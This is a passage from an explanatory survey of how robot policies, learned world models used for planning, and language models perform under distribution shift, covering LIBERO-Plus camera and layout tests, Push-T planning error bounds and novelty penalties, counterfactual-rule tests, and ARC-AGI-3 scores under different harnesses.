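|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| π0 (rerun) | *ΔWAM* | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 63.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 |
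| X-VLA | *ΔWAM* | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | *ΔWAM* | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and π0.5 score within about a percentage point of each other on the unchanged tasks, but up to 52 points apart when the camera moves. X-VLA performs well with a new starting pose but badly with a new camera position. The two sets of results for π0 differ by 47 points in the camera tests, so some of the collapse reported in 2025 may have come from the particular trained copy or test set-up.

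Other results from 2026 confirm that robustness has improved but remains uneven. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of the policy ABot-M0 that succeeded on 96.8% of standard tasks and, without further training, on 80.0% of altered ones. Its success rate was about 94% with new backgrounds and 95% with new lighting, but 66% with a moved camera and 61% with a new starting pose. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) failed only when the camera moved, which cut its success rate by 78.8 points to 9.8%.

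Whether the changes are modest, as Fei and colleagues describe them, depends on the measure. Some camera tests tilt the camera by as little as 2 degrees, while others move it up to 75 degrees around the scene or double its distance. Moving the camera changes where every object appears in the image, so a policy has to relate the image to the arm's movements in a new way even though the task is the same.

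Many robots have a second camera on the wrist, which these tests leave unchanged. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without it succeeded in 10.4% of the camera tests, compared with 56.4% for the standard version. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. A policy can therefore score well in the camera tests by relying on an input that never changed. To avoid this, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blocks the wrist camera during both training and testing, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

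### Reaching for absent objects and ignoring instructions

A failure after a camera move could be due to unfamiliar images alone, as in the recoloured Boxing game. LIBERO-PRO includes failures that are harder to explain this way. In one test, Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot had to put in a basket. The arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed on empty air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. As with the moved coin, the policy repeated a practised movement where it no longer made sense.

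The researchers also moved objects away from their usual places. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when objects were moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials with altered positions, and the other two succeeded in none. These results are much worse than those in the layout column of the table, but the two benchmarks move objects by different amounts, and the layout tests in LIBERO-Plus also include scenes where distracting objects are added and the target stays put. Fei and colleagues found that several policies coped well with the added objects but did much worse when the target moved.

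Policies can also take a shortcut by paying little attention to their instructions. Rewording the instructions had relatively little effect in LIBERO-Plus, which could mean that the policies understood the new wording or that they ignored the instructions. To find out, Fei and colleagues removed the text. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involved handling different objects, and much worse only on long tasks. When the researchers instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

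If each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, a policy can identify the task from the image without using the text. The image is then a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. A policy that ignores the text gets a perfect score for robustness to wording on a test that only rewords the instruction. Zhou and colleagues found that a robot made nearly the same movement when its instruction was "xxx".

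A policy that could carry out two tasks separately could still fail when an instruction combined them in a new way. One policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when asked to do one after the other.

### Combined changes and broader training

Testing one change at a time can also overstate reliability. A robot in a new kitchen will usually meet a new layout, lighting and camera angle together. If image noise removed the same share of a policy's successes whether or not the camera had moved, a policy with success rates of 97% in the original scene, 60% with a moved camera and 77% with image noise would succeed about 48% of the time with both changes (0.60 × 0.77 / 0.97). Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each combination of changes with OpenVLA-OFT, and consistently found fewer successes under combined changes than this kind of calculation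 predicts.

More varied training data helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from altered scenes. With a moved camera, it succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on the standard tasks. With a new starting pose, the improvement was much smaller, from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the training and test scenes, so the camera result shows that the policy can learn to handle a moved camera from examples, but not how it would handle a kind of change that was missing from its training.

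Some newer policies are also trained to predict future video, in the hope that they will learn how the world responds to their actions. *ΔWAM* argues that this teaches a policy too little about its actions, because most of a video shows backgrounds and untouched objects that can be predicted from the current image. The method varies each recorded action slightly in eight ways and uses a separate world model to predict the resulting videos. Training then gives extra weight to errors in the aspects of the future that differ between these predictions. On LIBERO-Plus, the resulting policy succeeded in 87.8% of tests, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM, an earlier policy that also trains on video prediction. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighting, because the new policy also learned from 100 hours of additional robot video and predicted changes from the current image instead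 of whole future images.

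## Planning with a learned model outside its training data

The policy in *ΔWAM* relied on a world model only during training. A planning agent queries its world model each time it chooses an action, so its choices depend on predictions about actions that may never have occurred in the training data.

### One planning cycle

In Push-T, a common test of such agents, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position in a flat simulated workspace. Maes and colleagues give the planner an image of the present scene and a goal image from 25 time steps later in the same recorded episode. The goal is reachable because the recorded agent reached it.

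The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which has these steps in their experiments:

1. The encoder converts both images into lists of numbers.
2. The planner draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions.
3. The predictor works out the final state for each sequence, five actions at a time.
4. The planner ranks the sequences by how close their predicted final states are to the goal, and keeps the best 30.
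5. It draws 300 new sequences around the average of those 30 and ranks them in the same way, for 30 rounds in all.
6. The agent carries out the average of the last 30 sequences, takes a new image and starts again.

One cycle scores 9,000 sequences and takes 45,000 predictor steps. An episode lasts at most 50 time steps, so the agent plans no more than twice.

Distribution shift can enter this cycle at several points. A new background colour may cause the encoder to misplace the block. A slipperier surface makes the predictor wrong, because the same push now moves the block farther. The search creates a shift even when the workspace is the same as in training, because random sequences contain movements no expert would make. From the second step on, the predictor also receives its own output as input, although it learned from encodings of real images.

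An error in one part of the system can pass to the others. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state no longer contains the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it, even if both work correctly with the state they receive.

### How errors add up over a plan

Suppose the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance *e* of the real one for every state and action. Suppose also that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the planner knows the reward for every state and action. How wrong can the predicted total reward of an *H*-step plan be?

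Imagine running the model and the real environment side by side, from the same state and with the same actions, and matching their random outcomes as closely as possible. While they are in the same state, the probability that they separate at the next step is at most *e*. The probability that they have separated by step *t* is therefore at most *te*. If they have separated, their rewards can differ by at most 1, so the expected rewards at step *t* differ by at most *te*. Adding this up over steps 0 to *H* − 1 gives

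*e*(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*H* − 1)) = *eH*(*H* − 1)/2.

For *e* = 0.01 and *H* = 50, the predicted return can be off by 12.25 out of a maximum of 50. The possible error as a share of the maximum is *e*(*H* − 1)/2, which is 4.5% for 10 steps, 24.5% for 50 and 49.5% for 100.

A simple case comes close to this limit. A robot walks along a ledge for up to 50 steps and earns 1 for each step. At every step it has a 1% chance of falling off, and after a fall it earns nothing. A model that leaves out the falls predicts a return of 50. The true average is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹ = 39.5, so the prediction is 10.5 too high.

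A planner's regret, the return it loses by not choosing the best plan, can be twice as large as the error in a single prediction. The predicted return might be 12.25 too low for the best plan and 12.25 too high for another, so a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return can have a regret of up to 24.5.

The Push-T models predict a single next state instead of a distribution, and total variation distance gives even a tiny displacement the maximum error, so it makes more sense to measure how far the predicted state is from the real one. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most *L*, the error after *H* steps is at most ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹). Over 50 steps, the bound is about 10ε for *L* = 0.9, 50ε for *L* = 1 and 1,164ε for *L* = 1.1. Contact between objects can push *L* above 1, because a slight difference in where the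 agent touches the block can determine whether the block slides or turns.

Nam and colleagues measured the prediction error of LeWorldModel, a model that learns its encoder and predictor together, on ordinary Push-T episodes. The mean squared error was 0.0074 over one predictor step and 0.167 over five. The root-mean-square error therefore grew about 4.7-fold over five times as many steps, which is close to the linear growth of the case *L* = 1.

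Replanning limits the damage because each new observation removes the error that has built up in the predicted state. But *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) points out that the planner still chooses each plan using unreliable predictions of the distant future. The paper also notes that predicting the outcome of several actions in one step, as the Push-T models do, shortens the chain of predictions but gives the model many more combinations of actions to learn.

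### Why a low training error does not limit the error of a plan

The bound requires a small error on the states and actions that the plan passes through. A small average error on the training data does not guarantee this. A model with an average error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the *e* in the example, could be completely wrong about one state-action pair in 10,000. If a 50-step plan begins with such a pair, the prediction and the real outcome diverge immediately, and the return can be off by 49.

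Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the frequency of a state-action pair in the training data and *d*(*s*, *a*) its frequency under the plan. The model's average error on the plan is at most its average training error multiplied by the largest value of *d*/μ. If the plan uses some pair 100 times as often as the training data do, this bound is at least 100 times the average training error, and if the plan uses a pair that never occurred in training, the training error gives no bound.

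The planner uses the model's own predictions to choose a plan after training, so no one knows in advance exactly which states and actions to measure the model's error on.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

The more plans a planner compares, the more it overestimates the score of the one it selects. If the errors are independent, the average overestimate rises from about 2.3 standard deviations for 64 equally good plans to about 3.8 for 9,000. In a real search the errors are correlated, because later rounds sample plans close to those that scored best earlier. Carrying out the average of 30 plans smooths out errors that affect only one of them, but does not remove an error shared by a group of similar plans. For example, if the predictor wrongly predicts that the block moves whenever the agent passes close to it, every plan that passes close to the block can score well, and each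 round of the search samples more of these plans.

The planner TD-MPC2 may be an example. It searches for actions using learned reward and value predictions and a learned policy that proposes actions. When Maes and colleagues trained it only on recordings of experts, it succeeded in 12% of Push-T episodes and 4% of episodes in a cube task. A policy that imitated the experts without a world model succeeded in 75% and 84%, respectively.

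Maes and colleagues conjecture that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike those in the recordings and that these actions caused prediction errors. In a plot of the model's internal states, expert episodes stayed among the training data, while TD-MPC2's episodes quickly moved away from it. The plot supports the claim that TD-MPC2's actions were unlike the recorded ones, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions were too optimistic outside the training data.

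When TD-MPC2 could act and learn at the same time, it performed about as well as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, or better, on nine simulated control tasks. In this setting, it tries actions that wrongly look promising and trains on their actual results. The nine tasks did not include Push-T, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this feedback.

Training a policy on imagined experience does not avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues note that such a policy can keep the model's biases even after it stops using the model.

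### Altered colours, sizes and shapes in Push-T

Maes and colleagues tested three world models on altered versions of Push-T. LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their encoders from the Push-T recordings, while DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder pretrained on a large collection of other images. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which planning succeeded. The target outline is a green T drawn in the workspace.

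| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of target outline | 14.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Colour of agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Size of target outline | 26.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Size of agent | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Size of block | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shape of agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
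| Shape of block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The paper's main results for the same models are much higher, at 94% for LeWorldModel, 78% for PLDM and 92% for DINO-WM. Those tests used starting positions and goals from expert recordings, while all the tests in the table, including the unaltered ones, used recordings of an agent that acted at random. The unaltered results in the table are 43, 27 and 72 points lower than the main results, although the workspace looked and behaved the same. Comparing an altered LeWorldModel result with the 94% would therefore wrongly attribute this difference to the new colour or shape as well.

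The paper doesn't report how many episodes each altered result is based on. The percentages are all even, which is consistent with 50 episodes, while 50.8% is consistent with 130 successes in 256. With 50 episodes and a true success rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 points. LeWorldModel's drops are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance. For DINO-WM, most of the altered results are indistinguishable from the unaltered 20%, so the table gives little evidence about whether its pretrained encoder makes it more robust. The clearest exception is PLDM, which succeeded slightly more often with a new agent shape than without any change.

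The colour changes are the easiest to interpret because they don't affect how the block moves. LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 14% when the target outline changed colour and to 32% when it moved, although the outline should not matter. The planner receives its goal as an image from the recording, and under the success criteria that Nam and colleagues give for this kind of test, only the agent's position and the block's position and angle count. Changes to the size or shape of the agent or block also alter how they touch, so the failures there may come from the predictor as well as the encoder.

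Maes and colleagues describe some of their changes as mild, but performance depended on the size of the change. LeWorldModel performed well with backgrounds close to the original white and with green ones, perhaps because its training images contained a green outline. It failed on strong reds, blues and purples. A few distracting squares in the image had little effect on the models' success rates, but the rates fell rapidly as more were added.

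To test whether failed plans had the worst predictions, the researchers ran 256 episodes in each of four settings, ranging from expert training recordings to random recordings with every factor altered. Prediction error rose from setting to setting, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure.

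That conclusion depends on how they measured the error. The predictor's target is the encoder's output for the later image. If the encoder fails to encode the block against a red background, the predictor can correctly predict an encoding without the block, and the measured error will be small. The measure also adds up all the differences between two encodings, while success may depend on the small part that describes where the agent meets the block. Low error is therefore poor evidence that a plan will work.

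### New goals that combine familiar parts

A new background colour may be outside the model's training range, but in *AnyGoal* only the combinations of positions, angles and actions are unfamiliar. Nam and colleagues trained models on four basic tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals. The table gives planning success in per cent for three of the tasks and their variants. The predictor in the last column received the true positions and angles instead of images, so it needed no encoder.

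| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | True-state predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push-T** (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Reach a corner without touching the block | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Lay the block across the target to form a plus | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |
| **Insert a peg** (training task) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
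| Move around the box without touching the peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 92.0 |
| Pull the peg out | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |
| **Move a cube** (training task) | 30.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Move the gripper without moving the cube | 7.3 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 95.3 |
| Grasp the cube by opposite edges | 27.3 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 18.7 |

Reaching a corner is easy, and the true-state predictor, trained on the same Push-T recordings, always succeeded. The recordings therefore contained enough information about how the agent moves. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM mostly failed, which suggests a problem with their encoders or with how their encodings represent distance from the goal. An image of the agent in a corner far from the block can be unfamiliar even if the agent's position and the block's position are each familiar.

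The Sensorimotor World Model did as well on this variant as on Push-T itself. It has the same basic design as LeWorldModel but is also trained to infer the action taken between two successive states. This encourages its encoder to keep information about what the agent can control. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since LeWorldModel receives three past images and the Sensorimotor World Model only one.

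Variants that require contact were harder even with true states. When the agent moves freely, its next position depends only on its current position and action, which the recordings cover well. When it pushes the block, the result also depends on the block's position and angle and on where the agent touches it, and many of these combinations are missing from the recordings. Compared with Push-T, one true-state predictor's one-step error was 1.2 times as high when avoiding the block and 476 times as high when forming a plus. The second ratio is so large partly because the error on Push-T was only 0.000005.

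Nam and colleagues used the variants only for testing, so there is no score from a model trained on pulling out pegs. Part of the low success rate on that task may be because the task is harder or the search is weak. The true-state predictor's 30% success rate on the original cube task shows that accurate inputs don't guarantee good planning. Nam and colleagues suggest that distance in the true-state coordinates may be a poor guide for the search.

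A simple two-room navigation task shows the difference between prediction and planning more clearly. Only the agent's position changes, so every image in the variant is familiar. All the models predicted 25 time steps ahead more accurately on the variant than on the original task. But LeWorldModel's planning success rate fell from 89% to 81%, and the rate for DriftWorld, which generates future images, fell from 90% to 73%. The Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM succeeded every time on both versions.

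The researchers also checked whether the model was taking the shortcut of predicting what the expert would do and ignoring the action. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in situations where the experts nearly always did the same thing, such as approaching the block from a distance. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but a weak response to the action doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

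### Missed grasps that look like successes

Developers also use world models as simulators, to test a robot's policy without running the robot. The benchmark WorldOracle gives such a model a real starting scene and the actions a real robot took, then compares the model's video with what happened. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O’Shei, 2026), a blog post that draws on an article in The Robot Report, describes a case in which the arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it.

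According to O'Shei, all seven models in the benchmark routinely make this kind of error. On one set of recordings, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position but 45.4 for the object it handled. Some gap is expected, because the actions largely determine where the arm goes, while the model has to predict whether the object follows.

The scores also fell over time. Cosmos 3 scored 54.0 over the first thirty seconds and 26.6 over complete episodes, and DreamDojo fell from 50.6 to 27.1. GE-Sim 2.0 fell much less, from 73.9 to 63.3, so a steep decline is not inevitable. O'Shei attributes the false successes to training on demonstrations, in which the object usually moves once the gripper has closed near it. This explanation is plausible and resembles the shortcut in *AnyGoal*, but the post cites no experiment that tests it.

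A model's errors don't average out if they all make success look more likely. Suppose a robot misses one grasp in ten and its simulator never shows a miss. A task with five grasps in a row would succeed every time in the simulator but only 59% of the time in reality (0.9⁵). A planner that uses the same model would rate closing the gripper just beside the fruit as highly as closing it around the fruit, because the model predicts that both plans lift the fruit. Wang and colleagues add that a simulator's evaluation of a policy is weaker evidence if the two are not independent. A policy and a simulator that learned from the same successful demonstrations could both lack experience of missed grasps.

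### Penalising unfamiliar predictions

One response is to keep the planner close to its training data. Jing and Boularias add a novelty detector to DINO-WM, in the form of a variational autoencoder. This is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from the code. They train it on encodings of the same images that the world model learned from. It should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a measure of novelty. The planner then minimises

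*L* = *L*_goal + *w* Σ *L*_novelty(*z*ᵢ),

where *L*_goal is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, *L*_novelty(*z*ᵢ) is the reconstruction error of the *i*-th predicted state, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested the method in simulations where a robot arm pushes loose particles, pushes a rope, or picks up and places a cloth. They deliberately used small training sets of random actions, with 100 recordings each for the particles and the cloth, and 1,000 for the rope. The table shows the average distance between the final scene and the goal for different values of *w*, so lower numbers are better.

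| Task | *w* = 0 (no detector) | *w* = 0.125 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.375 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Jing and Boularias report improvements of 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. These figures use the best of four weights for each task, and each average covers only five scenes. Picking the best of several noisy results overstates the gain, just as picking the plan with the best predicted outcome overstates how well that plan will work. The irregular results for the cloth suggest that the noise is considerable. Every weight improved on the original planner for both the rope and the cloth, so some benefit there seems likely, but a benefit for the particles is much less certain.

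Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the penalty also discourages good plans that lead through unfamiliar states. In the six-intersection town, it would penalize any route through E, even when the street from B to C is closed.

If the environment has changed, the penalty may not help the planner choose between plans. With a red background in Push-T, all the predicted states could be about equally unfamiliar, so the penalty would barely change the plans' ranking. The detector could still raise an alarm. Jing and Boularias mention earlier systems that switch to a fallback policy when a model's output looks anomalous.

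The detector also misses false predictions that look familiar, because it checks only the predicted states and not the actions that supposedly lead to them. Successful demonstrations often show a piece of fruit in a closed gripper, so the detector would probably not flag a missed grasp that the model predicts as a success. Similarly, one predictor learned from the fast-road trips that south always leads to F. F is a familiar place, so the detector would not flag the nonexistent one-minute route from A.

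A detector that scored each state and action together would flag this route, since no training trip goes south at A. It would also flag going south at B, the real first move of the detour, because no training trip does that either. The detector can't tell the two moves apart from the recorded trips, so the agent would have to try them or rely on other knowledge of the streets.

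## Language models and changed rules, stated or hidden

Researchers can state a changed rule in a language model's prompt or leave the model to discover it. The two tests measure different abilities, because only a model that has to discover the rule needs to choose informative actions and remember their results.

### Addition in base 9 and chess with swapped pieces

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave language models the same task under the usual rule and under an altered rule stated in the prompt. For example, 14 + 57 is 71 in base 10 but 72 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has learned it should handle both bases, while one that has mostly learned the results of common sums will answer 71 in both. The test has to use sums whose answers differ between the bases, because a sum like 12 + 34,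 which is 46 in either base, can't distinguish the two models.

In the chess task, the knights and bishops swap starting squares and the model judges whether an opening is legal. White can no longer open by moving a knight to f3, one of the most common first moves in ordinary chess, but can open by moving one to e3, which is normally impossible.

A model might score low on the altered version because it did not understand the new rule. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check with easy questions about the rule, such as which number follows 8 in base 9. If the model passes this check, a gap between its scores on the two versions is much better evidence of a reasoning failure.

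GPT-4 and the other closed models of the time did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not the prompt told them to reason step by step. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check, so misunderstanding does not explain its lower scores. Most scores on the altered versions were still above chance, which means the models had some of the general ability. Wu and colleagues concluded that this ability was limited and that the models' usual performance depended partly on familiar conditions.

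The gap does not show that the models lacked the procedure altogether. Someone who grew up adding in base 10 will also make more mistakes in base 9. Small drops in accuracy at each step can also produce a large gap in the final score. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time under the usual rule and 90% under the altered one, it will complete a five-step task correctly 95% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second.

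*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) divides tasks with changed rules into parts so that a tester can see which part a model fails. In its base-8 example, the model has to recognise that the number system has changed, that the digits 14 and 57 have not, and that the addition now involves converting to base 10 and back. The correct answer is 73. A model that identifies all of this but writes 74 has a different fault from one that treats the numbers as base 10.

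### How much of the gap remains

Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. This training did not remove the gap in the small models that *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested. Under stated rules that contradicted familiar facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The lower scores could mean that the models ignored the new rules or that the new problems were harder, but *Rethinking RL Evaluation* also examined the written reasoning and found the models reciting what they had memorised.

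*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested a visible but unannounced change by having models count the pieces in altered starting positions from chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess). Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) scored above 26%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which answered without extended reasoning, stayed below 10%. Reasoning seems to have helped, but most answers were still wrong. Some of these errors may come from misreading the image rather than from expecting a standard board, since o3 was right about 2% of the time when asked for the number of rows and columns on various game boards.

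These models are all more than a year old, and two of them are very small. The results show that reasoning training alone did not close the gap in 2025, but they do not measure the gap in the frontier models of 2026.

### Finding a rule that nobody states

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer the hidden rules of several games. The chess task has eight types of piece, each with its own rule of movement. A two-square diagonal move fits both the rule "exactly two squares diagonally" and the rule "any number of squares diagonally". If a third of all moves under the second rule covered two squares, five such moves in a row would have a probability of only 0.4%, so seeing them would make the first rule much more likely, though never certain. The paper found that reasoning at length before answering could make models worse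 at this kind of inference. Its scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment of whether each inferred rule matched the true one.

An agent that can act can try a one-square diagonal move and see whether the game allows it, instead of waiting for an example that reveals the rule. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested how well models choose such trials in a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance but did worse than o1. It repeated known combinations less often than older models did, but it made more failed attempts at new combinations than people or o1 did.

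*DiG-bench* (2026) extends the paired design to discovery by having models play the same games with and without being told the rules. A model that wins only when told the rules can evidently play the game but has trouble discovering them. The benchmark presents its games as text, which also reduces the role of vision. *DiG-bench* also rebuilds five games from ARC-AGI-3, a well-known visual test of discovery, as short strings of text. People needed fewer steps than the models on the originals, but not on the text versions. Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have been reading the grid. However, the text versions are only approximate, since some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

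### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each of its games takes place on a 64-by-64 grid and comes with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that writes programs to model unknown environments, reports 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for competitions.

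*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores players by the number of actions they need on first exposure. This includes the actions spent on exploration. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a*, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on the public games, reports that each game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent therefore can't make up for failing later levels by finishing the easy early ones quickly.

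The final percentage combines completion and efficiency, so a score of 30% could mean that an agent finished every level using 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on levels that carry 30% of the weight and never finished the rest.

The human baseline is also easy to misread because it leaves out players who gave up. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed a level, out of about 500 people tested. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

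### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

At the launch in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3*. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the best score to 30.16% at high reasoning effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness, the Provider Adapter. All these scores come from the semi-private games.

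OpenAI has since replaced this model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers the 17 November launch and gives results for office work, law and coding, but none for ARC-AGI-3. There was hardly any room left for improvement on the Provider Adapter.

Training on similar games may account for part of the rise to 30%. Anthropic has not explained the rise, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. Such training would make the benchmark less of a distribution shift, because a model could learn in advance what kinds of controls and goals these games tend to have. It would still have to discover the rules of each unreleased game by playing.

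These rules are also unfamiliar, but they do not contradict what a model has learned. ARC Prize designs the games to require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. A high score therefore does not show that the difficulty with base 9 has disappeared, since that difficulty arises when a new rule conflicts with a well-practised one.

### The same model with a better memory

Astra's two headline scores come from the same network playing the same games. On the Standard harness, the model selects what to write in its visible notes, which it carries forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The table shows the percentage scores for each reasoning setting.

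| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The 99.9% is the best of six similar results, so the fairest comparison is between 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning beats the Standard harness with maximum reasoning by 34 points. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness.

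In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

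Neither harness contains the rules of any game, and ARC Prize says the Standard one supplies all the information needed to solve the games. The extra points therefore come from the network's own earlier work, which the adapter keeps available. On this reading, Astra could discover the rules, but on the Standard harness it often failed to record in its notes what it had found. Memory alone was not enough for a high score, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games.

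The result without reasoning complicates this explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping a usable record of the whole game may therefore matter more than keeping the reasoning, but this can't be confirmed from the table because ARC Prize did not publish separate results for the two features. It is also unclear from the table why low reasoning effort did worse than no reasoning on the Standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the notes that survive.

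ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and that the harness treats all providers alike. OpenAI replies that a benchmark should test its models as people use them. The adapter result is more relevant to a company that deploys Astra with its memory features, while comparing networks from different developers requires a common interface.

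Other harnesses add more than memory. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver, rules for combat, a model of moving patrols and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. Strands Agents, a vendor of agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the vendor's harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The vendor presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize does not release the semi-private ones for general use. It is harder to judge the network alone from a score when the harness does more.

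Astra's notes resemble a world model that a person can read. They use a compact, invented shorthand to record where objects are, what the controls do and which sequences of moves are planned. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the notes as the kind of symbolic world model he has long advocated, but says the key unknown is how robust the ability is. One test, suggested by the Othello experiments, would be to change a rule in the notes and see whether the next moves follow the altered rule. ARC Prize reports no such test and acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

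### A key that stops working

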